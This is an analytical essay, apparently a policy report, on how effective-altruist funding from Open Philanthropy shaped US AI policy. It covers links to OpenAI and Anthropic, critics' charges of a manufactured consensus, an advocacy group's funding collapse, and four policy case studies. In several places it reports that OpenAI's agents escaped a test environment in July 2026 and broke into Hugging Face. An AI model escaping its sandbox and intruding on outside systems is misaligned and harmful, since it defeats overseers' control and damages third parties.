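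Politico's December 2023 follow-up, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, also supported this view. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the money for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". Representative Ted Lieu said very few people were asking him to regulate biased facial recognition. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant, in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to work on existential risks.

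Several of the critics would speak only anonymously because they feared losing money from EA-linked funders. Their anonymity makes their claims hard to check. It also points to a harm, because officials will get a misleading picture of how much experts agree if people in a field are afraid to criticize its main funder. Another harm was that Roel Dobbe, a systems safety researcher in the Netherlands, stopped describing his work as "AI safety" because he thought effective altruists had tainted the term.

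Berger replied for Open Philanthropy that focusing on catastrophe did not mean dismissing other research, and that people had called its pandemic work speculative before COVID. RAND said analysts could study catastrophic and everyday harms together, and CSET said some of its researchers emphasized everyday harms. Samuel Hammond of FAI also wanted Washington to address both kinds of harm, but in the same interview he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction", which was very close to what Raji feared.

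Recent events have weakened the claim that the danger was science fiction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Lieu had said in 2023 that he was unsure whether AI posed the threats that safety groups described. Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident as proof that the danger was no longer theoretical. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial that ran in Hindustan Times, observes that many recent incidents resemble scenarios from effective altruist blogs. These incidents don't resolve narrower objections, such as Raji's complaint that a funded study of chatbots and bioweapons described information anyone could find with Google.

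No one has properly tested the claim that catastrophic risk drew lawmakers' attention away from bias and privacy. Critics would have to show that lawmakers dropped or weakened a measure on either issue because catastrophic risk took its place, but they have offered only impressions. Lieu's remark does show that the lobbying was unbalanced. But an office can respond by hearing from more people, and the civil rights groups that briefed Congress in September 2023 had begun to make sure that offices did.

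### The links to OpenAI and Anthropic

The links between Open Philanthropy and the AI companies are so damaging because they undercut the defenders' claim that foundation-paid experts, unlike company lobbyists, have no stake in the result. Politico set out most of them in 2023:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the following year. Levine said that this was a grant for safety work and bought no shares.
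- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He pledged to put any returns into his philanthropy.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-person board. Matheny had just joined the trust that Anthropic set up to oversee its long-term purpose. Their employers said that neither had a financial interest in the company.
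- Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive.

Muehlhauser and Matheny held their seats in 2023 but may not hold them now. The grant and the investments were made in the past, though under Moskovitz's pledge any profit from Anthropic would add to his giving budget. Karnofsky's tie to Anthropic has become closer. By November 2026 he was working there and was still married to its president, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, an AFP report in Khaleej Times (2026). The report also says that Dario Amodei, once a key figure in the movement, now distances himself from it.

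Coefficient Giving's newer tie to Anthropic may matter more than any of these. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the fortunes that Anthropic and OpenAI would create by going public. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile article, puts the equity pledged to charity at well over $100 billion and predicts that much of it will go to a few EA-aligned organizations. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that the prospective donors are individuals. That is a fair legal distinction, but the donors' wealth would still depend on the value of a company that Coefficient Giving's grantees advise the government about.

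The money could also depend on companies that the grantees investigate. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which had received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, to help examine the Hugging Face break-in. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if donors hold AI shares, a fall in their price would cut funding for checks on AI companies just when those checks might be most needed. This is a prediction about future funding, since Coefficient Giving's money still comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune.

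Citing the links, Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench the few large companies able to meet its demands, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts funded by Open Philanthropy were recommending licenses. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones, a claim many AI experts disputed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition does not fit a plan to enrich Anthropic through licensing.

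Hanson offered an explanation other than greed, saying that many effective altruists believe fewer companies under closer watch would be safer. If he is right, Moskovitz's pledge to give away his profits would not answer Raji's objection, because licensing could entrench the leading companies whatever its supporters' motives.

Some people inside the movement think the links make funders too gentle with the companies. In *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the movement's online forum, one commenter cites the activist Holly Elmore's claim that many EA institutions avoid funding public campaigns for an AI pause because they want to keep their influence with the labs. Critics can therefore use the same links to accuse the network of serving the labs or of wanting to stop them. This makes the links weaker evidence of what the network wants but more useful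 politically, because critics on either side can list a marriage and an investment in one sentence, while defenders have to explain pledges, dates and the difference between a grant and a share.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports his argument of November 2025 that American distrust of AI is the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

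1. Hundreds of groups call for strict AI rules, but much of their money comes from a few EA donors, who have spent more than $1 billion.
2. In China, 83% of people in one poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States.
3. Americans think less of AI because these donors paid for propaganda against it, so the apparent consensus for regulation is manufactured.

The $1 billion figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has mapped the groups and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. The figure is plausible, and she is right that the money is concentrated. But the figure covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including laboratory research as well as advocacy, so it doesn't measure spending on public opinion.

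The poll is much weaker support, because China and the United States differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else that could affect attitudes to technology. To blame the donors, Sacks would need to show that opinion worsened where or when their money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. Later polling only partly supports him. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes autumn 2026 figures from the pollster David Shor, in which 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job loss, but 64% also thought it could threaten humanity's survival.

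Sacks has also questioned his opponents' motives. In May 2025 he said that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but that people were exaggerating them in pursuit of an "agenda". By October he was accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning it frightens officials into writing rules that keep out smaller competitors. In August 2026 he compared the testing body that Dario Amodei favors to a "DMV for AI", where models would wait in line for approval. These remarks appear in an admiring article, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026). thezvi objects that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their own employees from talking about extinction, and that some employees have resigned in order to speak. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* adds that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in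 technology companies, which is a reason to check his claims but does not refute them.

The demand for AI regulation seems to extend well beyond the people one donor network pays or persuades, which suggests the network did not manufacture it. By August 2026, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden were both calling for tougher action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models, as Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) notes. Bannon is not a perfectly independent case, because he had signed a letter from Humans First, a pro-Trump group that wants powerful models to require government approval. Effective altruists had a part in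 the group's origins, and Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that this led some Trump allies to suspect a fake grassroots campaign. But Bannon's signature does not show that effective altruists control what he believes.

Technology companies sought influence in Washington alongside the safety network. Companies and executives in the industry gave over $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, counts nearly $69 million in federal lobbying by five large technology companies in 2022. Sacks's account leaves this money out. His charge spread anyway, and by September 2026 a White House memo called effective altruism "globalist" and sectarian, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

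### What a map of connections can prove

In October 2026, The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published the most detailed version of the manufactured-consensus argument. It alleges a "premeditated effort" to turn the Hugging Face break-in into public support for slowing AI. The alleged sequence begins with an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees in July and continues with the investigation by Redwood and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. It ends in September with Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. The Review shows that many of the people involved have accounts on the EA Forum, used to work for EA organizations, share donors, or have married or dated one another, and it infers from these ties that they acted together.

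Such links are common in a small field, so finding them proves little. If, say, four in five experienced AI safety researchers had a link of this kind, three investigators chosen purely for skill would all have one about half the time. The Review never estimates how common the links are. It also traces the leaders or donors of two groups that supported the July letter, but not the 1,300 people who signed it. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* has the same problem. It grew out of posts tracing the money behind the most prominent people calling for a slowdown, and tracing that money cannot show how many others with no EA connection wanted one too.

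The Review's evidence about timing is better. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. Three accounts reposted the resignation within 15 minutes, although his account was new and had no followers. Coxon had clearly arranged the interview beforehand. He may also have told some allies what was coming, or they may have looked for his post after reading the Journal. A planned resignation is ordinary publicity, and it doesn't show that anyone planned the other events. The first of those was a break-in by OpenAI's own agents, which OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate. The Review would need something like an instruction, an internal message or a grant that required recipients to join the campaign to prove central direction, and it cites none.

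There is more direct evidence that the movement wanted its people in government. Matheny told an effective altruism conference in 2017 that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior ones could bring great influence. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, an unnamed former Defense Department official says Matheny has since deliberately placed people who share his views. RAND replied that Matheny wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service, and that RAND does not approach AI as an existential threat. The speech shows a strategy for getting people into government, but not that they took orders once there. Venkatasubramanian saw the same approach in the Washington network of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

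Shared funding proves only that two groups are connected. According to The Stanford Review, Redwood and Encode AI, one of the groups behind the July letter, both receive money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. A lawmaker who hears the same warning from both should judge each argument on its merits, but should not treat their agreement as coming from two unconnected sources. The lawmaker can do that only by knowing who funds them, which is what Skaggs asked for in 2023.

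## The view that the money was needed but badly given

Horizon could probably have published Open Philanthropy's share of its budget, as Skaggs wanted, and still placed the same fellows in the same offices. Some people inside the AI safety movement, and some outsiders who sympathize with it, think much of the reputational damage could likewise have been avoided without losing expertise. They believe the field needed the money, and they blame the damage on how donors gave it.

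People who hold this view make four complaints: too much of the money came from one donor, recipients disclosed their ties poorly, one small circle held the grants and the jobs at think tanks and AI companies, and donors who feared for their reputation paid for quiet research instead of open advocacy. Few people make all four, and the complaints can conflict. A donor who wants to be less conspicuous might spread small grants among many research groups, which would not satisfy a critic who wants a loud campaign for an AI safety law.

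### One main donor

Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, call Open Philanthropy the field's main grantmaker and put its grants at $330 million by 2023, a figure that includes technical research as well as policy. They say it is hard to overstate what this money did for the field. It paid for conferences, fellowships and the training of young researchers, and it made new organizations possible. The complaint is that the same grants also let Open Philanthropy spread its "strategic preferences and ideology" through all of these channels.

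A field with few donors also depends on their good behavior. Campos and Schiff cite the Bankman-Fried scandal as an example and suggest that a broader base of support would make the field more resilient. A broader base would mainly limit how much of the field any one donor could damage. It would also add donors who might disgrace their grantees, since Bankman-Fried's foundation was a new source of money for AI safety.

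In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht expects employees of AI companies to spend heavily on AI policy once their companies go public. He wants them to, but he warns that money flowing "too narrowly and visibly" galvanizes opponents and could make the whole subject toxic for politicians. He notes that high-profile spending by the AI industry has already led candidates to avoid commenting on AI. If he is right, conspicuous money from any source can provoke this reaction, and effective altruism may have less to do with it than its critics think. Leicht is warning future donors, so his essay isn't evidence of what Open Philanthropy's grants did. Still, his account fits Sacks's campaign well, since one very large donor is much easier to attack than 50 medium-sized ones.

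Leicht argues that narrow funding also limits which policies are considered. His example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June 2026. It would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and strengthen the government's AI testing center. In exchange, it would override many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

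Leicht liked the draft and admits that this biases him. He also concedes that it was probably never going to pass and that the groups had reasons to oppose it. They expected a better deal later, and their alliance with labor unions and child safety groups would never have traded away the state laws. He complains that there was no comparable group to back the draft. A politician who cares about frontier AI but disagrees with the alliance on other subjects might conclude that proposing a compromise only leads to an attack ad. More groups would not have stopped ARI from running its ads, but one of them might have defended Trahan.

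There are more funders now than when Open Philanthropy started. *Closing the LTFF*, which announces the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, says that few others were funding AI safety when the fund began in 2017. Several funders have since set up large programs, including some in policy. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025), who helps choose recipients for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, writes that he struggled to find applicants worth funding in 2021. By 2025 there were many, and a number of them were outgrowing what the fund could give. His account partly excuses the early concentration of funding, because a second large donor in 2021 might not have found much to fund, but it is less of an excuse for later years.

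### Quiet research and open advocacy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is a well-documented test case for the complaint about advocacy. It launched in 2023 to press Congress for strong AI safety laws, and it promised to tell policymakers explicitly that the risk of extinction was its motive. Its first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can lobby far more freely than a charity but cannot offer donors a tax deduction.

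Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director, published an appeal for money in May 2025. By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices and written a model bill that would require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small federal office block the release of any system whose audit was inadequate. CAIP had never employed more than ten people full-time. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left.

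Green-Lowe wrote that in 2024 several donors each gave the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) at least $100,000 after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Eight funders turned it down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. He said none of them could share a specific criticism. Some preferred other groups, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. That June, CAIP stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It said a restart would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months. Six months would cost about $900,000, less than a tenth of the two-year research grant that IAPS received the same year.

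In a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal, someone who works in government relations suggested that press coverage had scared donors away. Articles such as Politico's had linked advocacy groups to their funders, which made it riskier for a well-known donor to support federal policy work. The commenter did not know whether this had affected any decision about CAIP.

Open Philanthropy's rejection email to CAIP contains a hint that concern about reputation may have played a part. Open Philanthropy said it set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, partly because of their tax treatment and partly because of "heightened sensitivities". It did not say what the sensitivities were, and they could as easily have been legal or political as reputational. Its other reasons were ordinary. It admired CAIP's policy ideas but doubted the group's political skill and lobbying record, and it thought several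 other advocacy groups were doing great work.

Other facts also count against fear as the main explanation. CAIP found money easy to raise in 2024, after Politico had published its investigation in October 2023. One of CAIP's former staff later acknowledged that it had hired too quickly and lost two of its founding team early. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund feared that CAIP would blur its message about extinction to win influence, which is almost the opposite of the worry the commenter described. Fear for reputation may well have raised the standard for every advocacy group, but it doesn't explain why CAIP in particular failed to meet it.

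Another commenter suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had hurt CAIP. The commenter gave Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded CAIP, as a counterexample.

Tax law explains some of the wider gap between research and advocacy. CAIP's director estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. A colleague of his guessed that about $20 million of roughly $800 million in yearly AI safety spending went to direct advocacy. He stressed that this was a rough figure, and the total includes laboratory research, which nobody would expect to involve lobbying. In the discussion under *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, one participant argues that the shortage is worst at the boundary between tax-deductible charities and 501(c)(4) groups. Many foundations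 and donor-advised funds cannot give to 501(c)(4) groups. This is a weaker excuse for Open Philanthropy than for most funders, since it had become a company partly so that it could recommend payments that are difficult for a private foundation to make. It did recommend a significant gift to ARI.

It was also reasonable to prefer research because a poor paper mostly wastes money, while poor advocacy can turn one party against the cause or lock in a bad law. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 about crude publicity and premature regulation. The ads against Trahan support his concern, since they attacked a politician who was offering much of what safety groups wanted.

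But caution also had drawbacks. Green-Lowe argued that Congress was ready to listen in spring 2023, when prominent AI researchers and executives were warning of disaster, and that the movement wasted the chance because it had no concrete policy to offer and no network to push for one. He was not quite right that it had no policy, since RAND's Alstott was privately circulating his licensing plan that April. But a campaign can do little with a plan that its supporters cannot mention in public, so the episode supports Green-Lowe's broader complaint about quiet work.

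### The same few people

CAIP's difficulties also show how a small circle of advisers can affect funding decisions. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told CAIP that he was no Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. Green-Lowe reported that other donors had relied on what third parties told them. If the funders were asking the same few people, their eight refusals may have reflected only two or three separate judgments. CAIP's director later went through the public profiles of AI safety staff at five large funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation.

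This weakens the case for the most popular remedy, finding more donors. Coefficient Giving already shares some proposals with other philanthropists, so a think tank could easily gain backers while one organization's staff still did most of the evaluation. Opponents would see a single network splitting its funding among several donors. A new donor helps more if it sometimes disagrees with Coefficient Giving about whom to fund, or comes from outside EA altogether. By that standard, the Hewlett Foundation's $2 million for CSET probably did more for CSET's independence than the same sum from another effective altruist would have.

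Adding donors is less likely to fix the field's ties to the companies. Campos and Schiff ask readers to imagine environmental activists and oil executives working together as close friends. They think the AI field's ties may keep its core organizations from funding anything the leading companies would find too hostile, and they call the potential for conflicts of interest real. They also credit the ties with a success in 2023, when the heads of nearly all the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures brought the statement wide coverage. A movement without ties to the industry would have been more independent but would have struggled to get them.

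### Dropping the label or explaining it

Berger admits that the label carries "a lot of baggage", and he also told Smith that being seen as weird "is a cost". He accepts this because he thinks philanthropy is the natural source of money for causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority support. He still endorses EA's goal, but doesn't think EA or any other community has a monopoly on doing good well. His position is sensible for a funder with vaccine developers on its staff, but less useful to a think tank analyst who takes the money and can't choose how opponents describe that money.

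Anthropic's leaders have gone further and rejected the term, as Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

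Despite their denials, both Amodeis appeared in the memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House, listed them among the people who built the EA network. He called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot" and included Daniela's marriage to Karnofsky. The Amodeis could have these ties and still be truthful in saying they don't identify with EA. But "I don't identify with that terminology" will sound evasive to someone who has just read about the marriage.

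The disavowals may not have made things worse. Curi and Caputo report that people around Trump already regarded Dario Amodei as the chief spokesperson for AI safety and disliked his politics, so the adviser would probably have named him anyway. Still, the example shows that rejecting the label can gain a person little when opponents can point to public records.

Coefficient Giving's change of name has the same weakness. The announcement didn't mention EA, and an opponent can present that omission as proof of the real motive for the change. The new name also didn't stop Smith from reminding readers ten months later that the organization used to be Open Philanthropy and that its founders had sympathized with EA. Even an ordinary legal separation can look suspicious, as it did when Skaggs wondered whether Horizon's independence was a mask.

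The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but doesn't direct it, has chosen to explain itself. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP for a report in Khaleej Times that the ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith, and that the scrutiny since the summer of 2026 is a chance to be more open. He wants people to know that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, but concedes that this sometimes means nobody tells its story.

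The main advantage of Robinson's approach is that nobody can accuse him of hiding. It should work best on people who have the facts wrong, but it will do little to persuade officials who know that EA also buys malaria nets and still object to its AI policy. Robinson said the movement was growing again and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York, but attendance is evidence of how supporters feel, not of how Washington sees the movement.

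Fuller disclosure also answers the charge of concealment, but it gives hostile writers better material, at least at first. In an appeal for donations, Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP had helped move press coverage away from the movement's funding and toward its policy proposals by building relationships with journalists and being frank about its aims. He counted 46 appearances in the press but gave no figures for the change in coverage. CAIP also had no Open Philanthropy money to disclose, so its experience is a poor guide for groups that have it.

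This is typical of the evidence on the label. People who work in AI policy discuss it on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, but hardly any try to judge its net effect. Those who do mostly offer impressions of press coverage or guesses about donors. A useful judgment would have to compare how offices treated similar advice from people with and without the label.

### Money and label as separate choices

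Open Philanthropy's money was bound to carry some association with EA. Berger told Smith that Open Philanthropy took up AI, when most people found the idea weird, because a small chance of a very large outcome seemed to justify the attention. That is EA reasoning, and any competent reporter could have traced it. A different donor might have avoided the association, but would have needed some other reason to care about AI in 2016.

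The funders and the groups they paid had more choice over how strong the association was. CSET hired mostly from national security, and its staff would have had credibility with officials whoever paid them. Politico still counted CSET as part of the network, so the separation was only partial, but it is hard to dismiss a former Pentagon planner as a member of an online subculture. Other decisions strengthened the association without adding expertise. Muehlhauser did not need a seat on Anthropic's board to give grants to think tanks, and Horizon's fellows would have known just as much about AI if Horizon had told Politico who paid for them.

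More careful giving was therefore a third option, besides having both the money and the label or having neither. In the invented example from the start, the money added six specialists and the label led to two lost meetings. Suppose that more careful giving would have added five specialists and lost one meeting. A defender of the actual giving may be right that six specialists were worth losing two meetings, but would also have to argue that the sixth specialist was worth losing the second meeting.

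Disclosure and fewer ties to Anthropic would have taken away almost no policy capacity, so the damage from secrecy and from those ties is the hardest to defend. Waiting for more donors could have taken away much more, because CSET might have lost its head start on the rush of 2023.

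## Whether the funded expertise changed what government did

All of these complaints about how donors gave the money rest on the assumption that the people it paid for influenced policy. Four decisions can be used to test that assumption, because in each one a specialist or institution that Open Philanthropy had supported was close to the people who decided. That closeness is easy to show, but whether it changed the outcome is much harder to establish. An official who wants to restrict chip sales will look for an expert who favors restricting them, so the expert's presence may be a result of the policy rather than its cause.

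### The chip export controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sharply restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Companies now needed a hard-to-get license to sell the chips there. Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules largely deprived China of the computing power it needs to train AI at scale.

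CSET had argued for such controls for more than two years. Its researchers Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan published papers recommending tighter export rules. In September 2020 Matheny, then CSET's director, urged a House committee to back controls on chipmaking equipment that allied countries would adopt too. Matheny then held senior White House technology posts from March 2021 to June 2022, and Khan joined the National Security Council in April 2021.

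The best documents concern a third person from CSET, Ben Buchanan. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and asked him to help write AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. So taxpayers paid for his White House work, while Open Philanthropy had paid for the center he came from. The article also cites Semafor's description of him as "one of the key architects" of Biden's attempt to restrict chip exports. By December 2024 he was the White House special adviser for AI, as CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) records. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington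 think tank.)

Officials with no CSET background had their own reasons for the export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* treats his statement as the strategy behind the rule, which it calls the most expansive export control action in decades. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, cited China's threat to the United States and its allies. According to JD Supra's *Export controls on chips to China*, BIS believed that national security required it to act without waiting for talks with the Netherlands and Japan to finish.

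The government also departed from the funded experts' advice in two ways. Matheny had wanted allies to join, but the Biden administration acted alone. The National Security Commission on AI, on which Matheny sat, had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics, which is close to the limited lead that Sullivan rejected.

People and ideas link CSET strongly to the controls, but CSET's role explains less well why the United States acted at all. Sullivan and Estevez had both the authority and a military motive, and Matheny had left the White House four months before the rule came out. CSET probably mattered most to the design of the controls. Officials who wanted to slow China's AI had to know which chips and machines China could not replace, and Khan had been publishing on that subject before he joined them.

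### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In October 2023 Matheny, by then running RAND, told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. The export controls were probably the revised chip rules that BIS issued that month. The executive action was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30.

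Much of the order has no known connection to RAND. The summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination, lost jobs and the government's own use of AI, as well as safety. The claims about RAND mainly concern section 4, which required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop safety standards and required companies building the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

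The fullest public statement of the case is a hostile letter that Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee, sent to Matheny in September 2024, demanding an account of RAND's part in the order. The letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. It also cites RAND's own account, which was that it had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts differ on how much RAND contributed, but in both, RAND advised the White House on the order's contents before Biden signed it.

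Cruz's letter wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The letter also says that Matheny "openly admitted" helping to draft the order, but his quoted remark was that RAND's analyses had informed the order.

The letter's most specific argument is that the order contains all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. The official, Alstott (2023), made them in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, testimony given on September 19, less than six weeks before the signing. If RAND was already advising the White House that month, the testimony and the order would naturally overlap, so the match wouldn't be separate evidence of influence. The order's length also weakens the argument. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team* cites a Brookings finding that it was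 the longest AI order ever written, so many advisers could probably have found their recommendations in it.

The hearing does show how much access these institutions had. Alstott and CSET's Murdick were two of the three witnesses listed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023), and the third was Gregory Allen of CSIS. Senator Mitt Romney said that what he heard from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

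But access did not lead to the licensing system that Alstott and Matheny had called for, either in the order or in a law passed by Congress. The reporting duty was a much milder measure, and leading AI companies had partly prepared the way for it by voluntarily agreeing to share safety information with the Biden administration. There is good evidence that RAND contributed to section 4, but it is much less clear that the section would have looked very different without RAND.

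### Who staffed the testing institute

The executive order also gave work to the AI Safety Institute, a new body at NIST that was to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce named five new leaders to join the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, and chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

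Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, had the clearest link to effective altruism money. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had supported, and started the model-testing project that became METR. His job was to design and run tests for capabilities that might threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. Earlier, he had led a team at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers.

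The institute's other leaders came from elsewhere. Adam Russell had managed research programs at DARPA and IARPA, Rob Reich was a political scientist at Stanford, Mark Latonero had worked on AI in the White House, and Mara Campbell had helped run another part of the Commerce Department. So the institute's leaders, at least, did not all come from one network.

Christiano's appointment was important for what the institute did, however. Few people outside the AI companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and he had started one of the leading projects that did. The institute would have existed without him, because the Biden administration had decided to create it. But it would probably have had to borrow more of its methods from the companies whose models it was testing, or spend longer developing its own.

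### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed that American customers should get advanced AI chips before buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. He submitted the proposal, the GAIN AI Act, on September 2 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, with Democrat Elizabeth Warren as his partner (Congressional Record, 2025). Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and while the fellow was there, his office worked with Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. This was before Banks's staff drafted the bill. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation.

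The fellow probably had an opportunity to help, since the office was working on chips and China during the fellowship and specialists are there to be consulted. But the published facts do not show what the fellow worked on, or whether the fellow was still there when the drafting began. The office's silence is not evidence either way, because an office might ignore such a question to protect a junior employee or avoid a hostile story, or because nobody got around to answering it.

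The fellow's presence alone proves little, because some fellows in other offices worked mostly on other subjects. In 2023 Senator Todd Young's office told Politico that its Horizon fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was mostly helping with a biotechnology commission. The Senate Commerce Committee said that its AI fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act. Other fellows have worked on export controls. According to Horizon's own profile of him, a data scientist placed at BIS researched how the controls might reduce combined AI and biological risks. A similar profile of Banks's fellow, or a draft of the bill with the fellow's comments, would be stronger evidence.

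Both senators had motives for supporting the bill that did not depend on a fellow's influence. Banks told Steve Bannon's podcast that the bill was "simply an American first amendment". Warren said it would stop small businesses and startups from waiting in line behind China's technology giants. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) quotes both and reports that the Senate passed the bill in a package of amendments it considered uncontroversial.

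The link through advocacy is better documented. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), for which Open Philanthropy had recommended a significant gift, publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, as did Microsoft, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. The White House also opposed it, and Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it.

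In December lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. Even if the fellow had written the entire act, it would show influence on a senator's proposal, not on the law. Of the four cases, this one has the weakest link to the funded expertise and, so far, the smallest effect.

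### What survived the change of administration

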